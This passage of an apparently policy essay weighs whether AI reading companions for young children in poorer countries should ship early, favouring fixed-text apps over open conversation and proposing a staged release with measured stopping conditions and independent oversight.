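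A fixed-text tool can still fail a child badly, for example by asking her to read the line again after she says someone hurt her. But local adults can check all its replies in advance, which they cannot do for a model.

Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing young children's reading gains from fixed text and open conversation. The gains in Uttar Pradesh and Accra came from tools that kept to written stories, so children can progress without conversation. Conversation may well help with comprehension, since experiments by Xu's and Cheng's teams found benefits when a machine asked questions and responded to the answers. A tool that plays a recorded question and then pauses can't respond to the child's answer. Bounded conversation could provide that response while limiting the subjects a child can raise, so the comprehension benefit is a poor reason to release open conversation.

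A maker can also use a language model where no child will talk to it. The developers of the Ghanaian programme use generative AI to write lesson plans faster, and teachers then deliver the lessons. Andersen and colleagues report a similar gain in a non-randomised pilot in Uganda, after the developers adapted the lessons this way.

The fourth premise is probably true of fixed-text tools in a village with no coached teachers and no phone tutors, but probably not of open conversation, because a fixed-text tool is safer and seems likely to provide most of the gain in early reading. The argument therefore supports releasing a carefully checked reading app soon, but without open conversation.

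### Whether early release is fair

The "better than nothing" argument is most troubling because it sets a lower standard for children who have less. A companion that would be unacceptable in Kent can be accepted in Kwale because the school there has 60 pupils to a class. Under this argument, a company may sell a worse product to a government whose schools are worse. The company also learns from its mistakes on poor children and may later sell the improved version to rich ones. In a review of AI in education, EdTech Hub lists helping teachers to resist "AI neocolonialism" among its next steps.

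Supporters of early release can reply that delay harms the same children. Pupils who miss basic reading skills early rarely catch up, according to LIRNEasia's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Improve Foundational Literacy and Numeracy* (2025). If a ministry waits two years for a perfect app, a seven-year-old will be nine before she can use it. She and her mother may prefer a flawed app now. It is not obvious that decision-makers abroad show them more respect by withholding the app than by selling it to them unfinished.

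The argument that an imperfect companion is better than none is a good one, but it only supports releasing companions that are likely to help. A child could lose a great deal by going two years without a reading app, but she would lose much less if she had one that does not chat. It is fair to give poor children a plainer companion for a while, but not one that its maker would consider too dangerous for its own customers' children.

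The fairness of a trial also depends on what the comparison group gets. In Accra, the waiting children used the tutor in the second half of the study, so every child had a turn. A ministry can do the same by introducing an app in some schools this year and in others next year. During the first year, it can use the later schools to see what happens without the app.

### A staged release

A maker can reduce the harm from delay by releasing the companion in stages, starting with fixed text. The figures below are starting points for local reviewers to debate.

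| Stage | What to measure | What should stop expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent speakers and local teachers try it before any child does | Errors in the stories; replies to 200 remarks that local children make | A severe reply, or no fluent speakers to judge the replies |
| About 30 children use it, each with an adult beside them | False corrections; tears; what children say apart from the story | False corrections on more than one correct word in 100, or children who often end upset |
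| Several dozen schools, with a comparison group | Reading scores, including after a holiday; weekly use; results for the weakest readers | No gain over storybooks, or no gain for the weakest readers |
| One district at a time | Complaints; answers to test alerts; a sample of consented sessions | A severe failure, or a test alert that nobody answers |

A speech recogniser can pass the first two stages without helping children learn to read. Education Week (2025) reports that SoapBox Labs, which makes speech recognition for children, has shown that its tool recognises pupils' speech accurately, but that no published study examines its effect on reading achievement. The research organisation IDinsight's *Can AI strengthen foundational learning in African classrooms?* ranks evidence of better learning above evidence that users like a tool or that teachers change their practice.

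The third stage has to be large. Even with 48 classrooms, the Sierra Leone trial could barely rule out an effect of zero, so a pilot in five schools would not show whether a companion works. Onecourse, the tablet software now going into Malawi's primary schools, went through trials of 8 and 14 weeks before an eight-month one (Imagine Worldwide, *An 8-month RCT in Malawi*, 2020). The comparison group should get printed stories and the same reading time, which would answer the question Google's pilot left open.

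Generated conversation should go through its own stages of testing after the fixed-text version has passed. One cautious first stage is to have a person approve every reply. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Expert tutors revised each message the model drafted until they would have been happy to send it themselves. The pupils did at least as well on every learning measure as pupils who chatted with human tutors.

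Small children will not wait while a tutor edits a spoken reply, so researchers could instead have the model draft replies that no child hears. A child would use the fixed-text app in a session that her family has agreed to let the team record, and fluent speakers would later mark the replies the model drafted for her. After several thousand such replies, the team would know much more about the model without having exposed any child to it. This method cannot show how a conversation would have continued, so the team would still need to run supervised sessions at school afterwards.

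The maker, the ministry and local child-protection workers should write down the stopping conditions before the first child takes part, because after a year of work and a launch event with the minister, everyone will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Someone who does not depend on the maker for money should have the power to stop the expansion. After a severe failure, the maker should turn off generated conversation everywhere until it understands the cause. One failure in *n* conversations raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and another failure may soon follow on a different phone.

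The count of clean conversations should also restart when the model changes. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial. That was reasonable in a study of learning, since schools will always use the current version, but thousands of clean conversations with the old model are only indirect evidence about the safety of the new one.

If a maker finds a harmful mistake in a story on offline phones, somebody has to visit every house that has the story. The maker should therefore keep a list of the mentors who installed the app and the villages where they installed it. The mentors can replace the faulty story and leave the other stories on the phone, so the child can keep reading.
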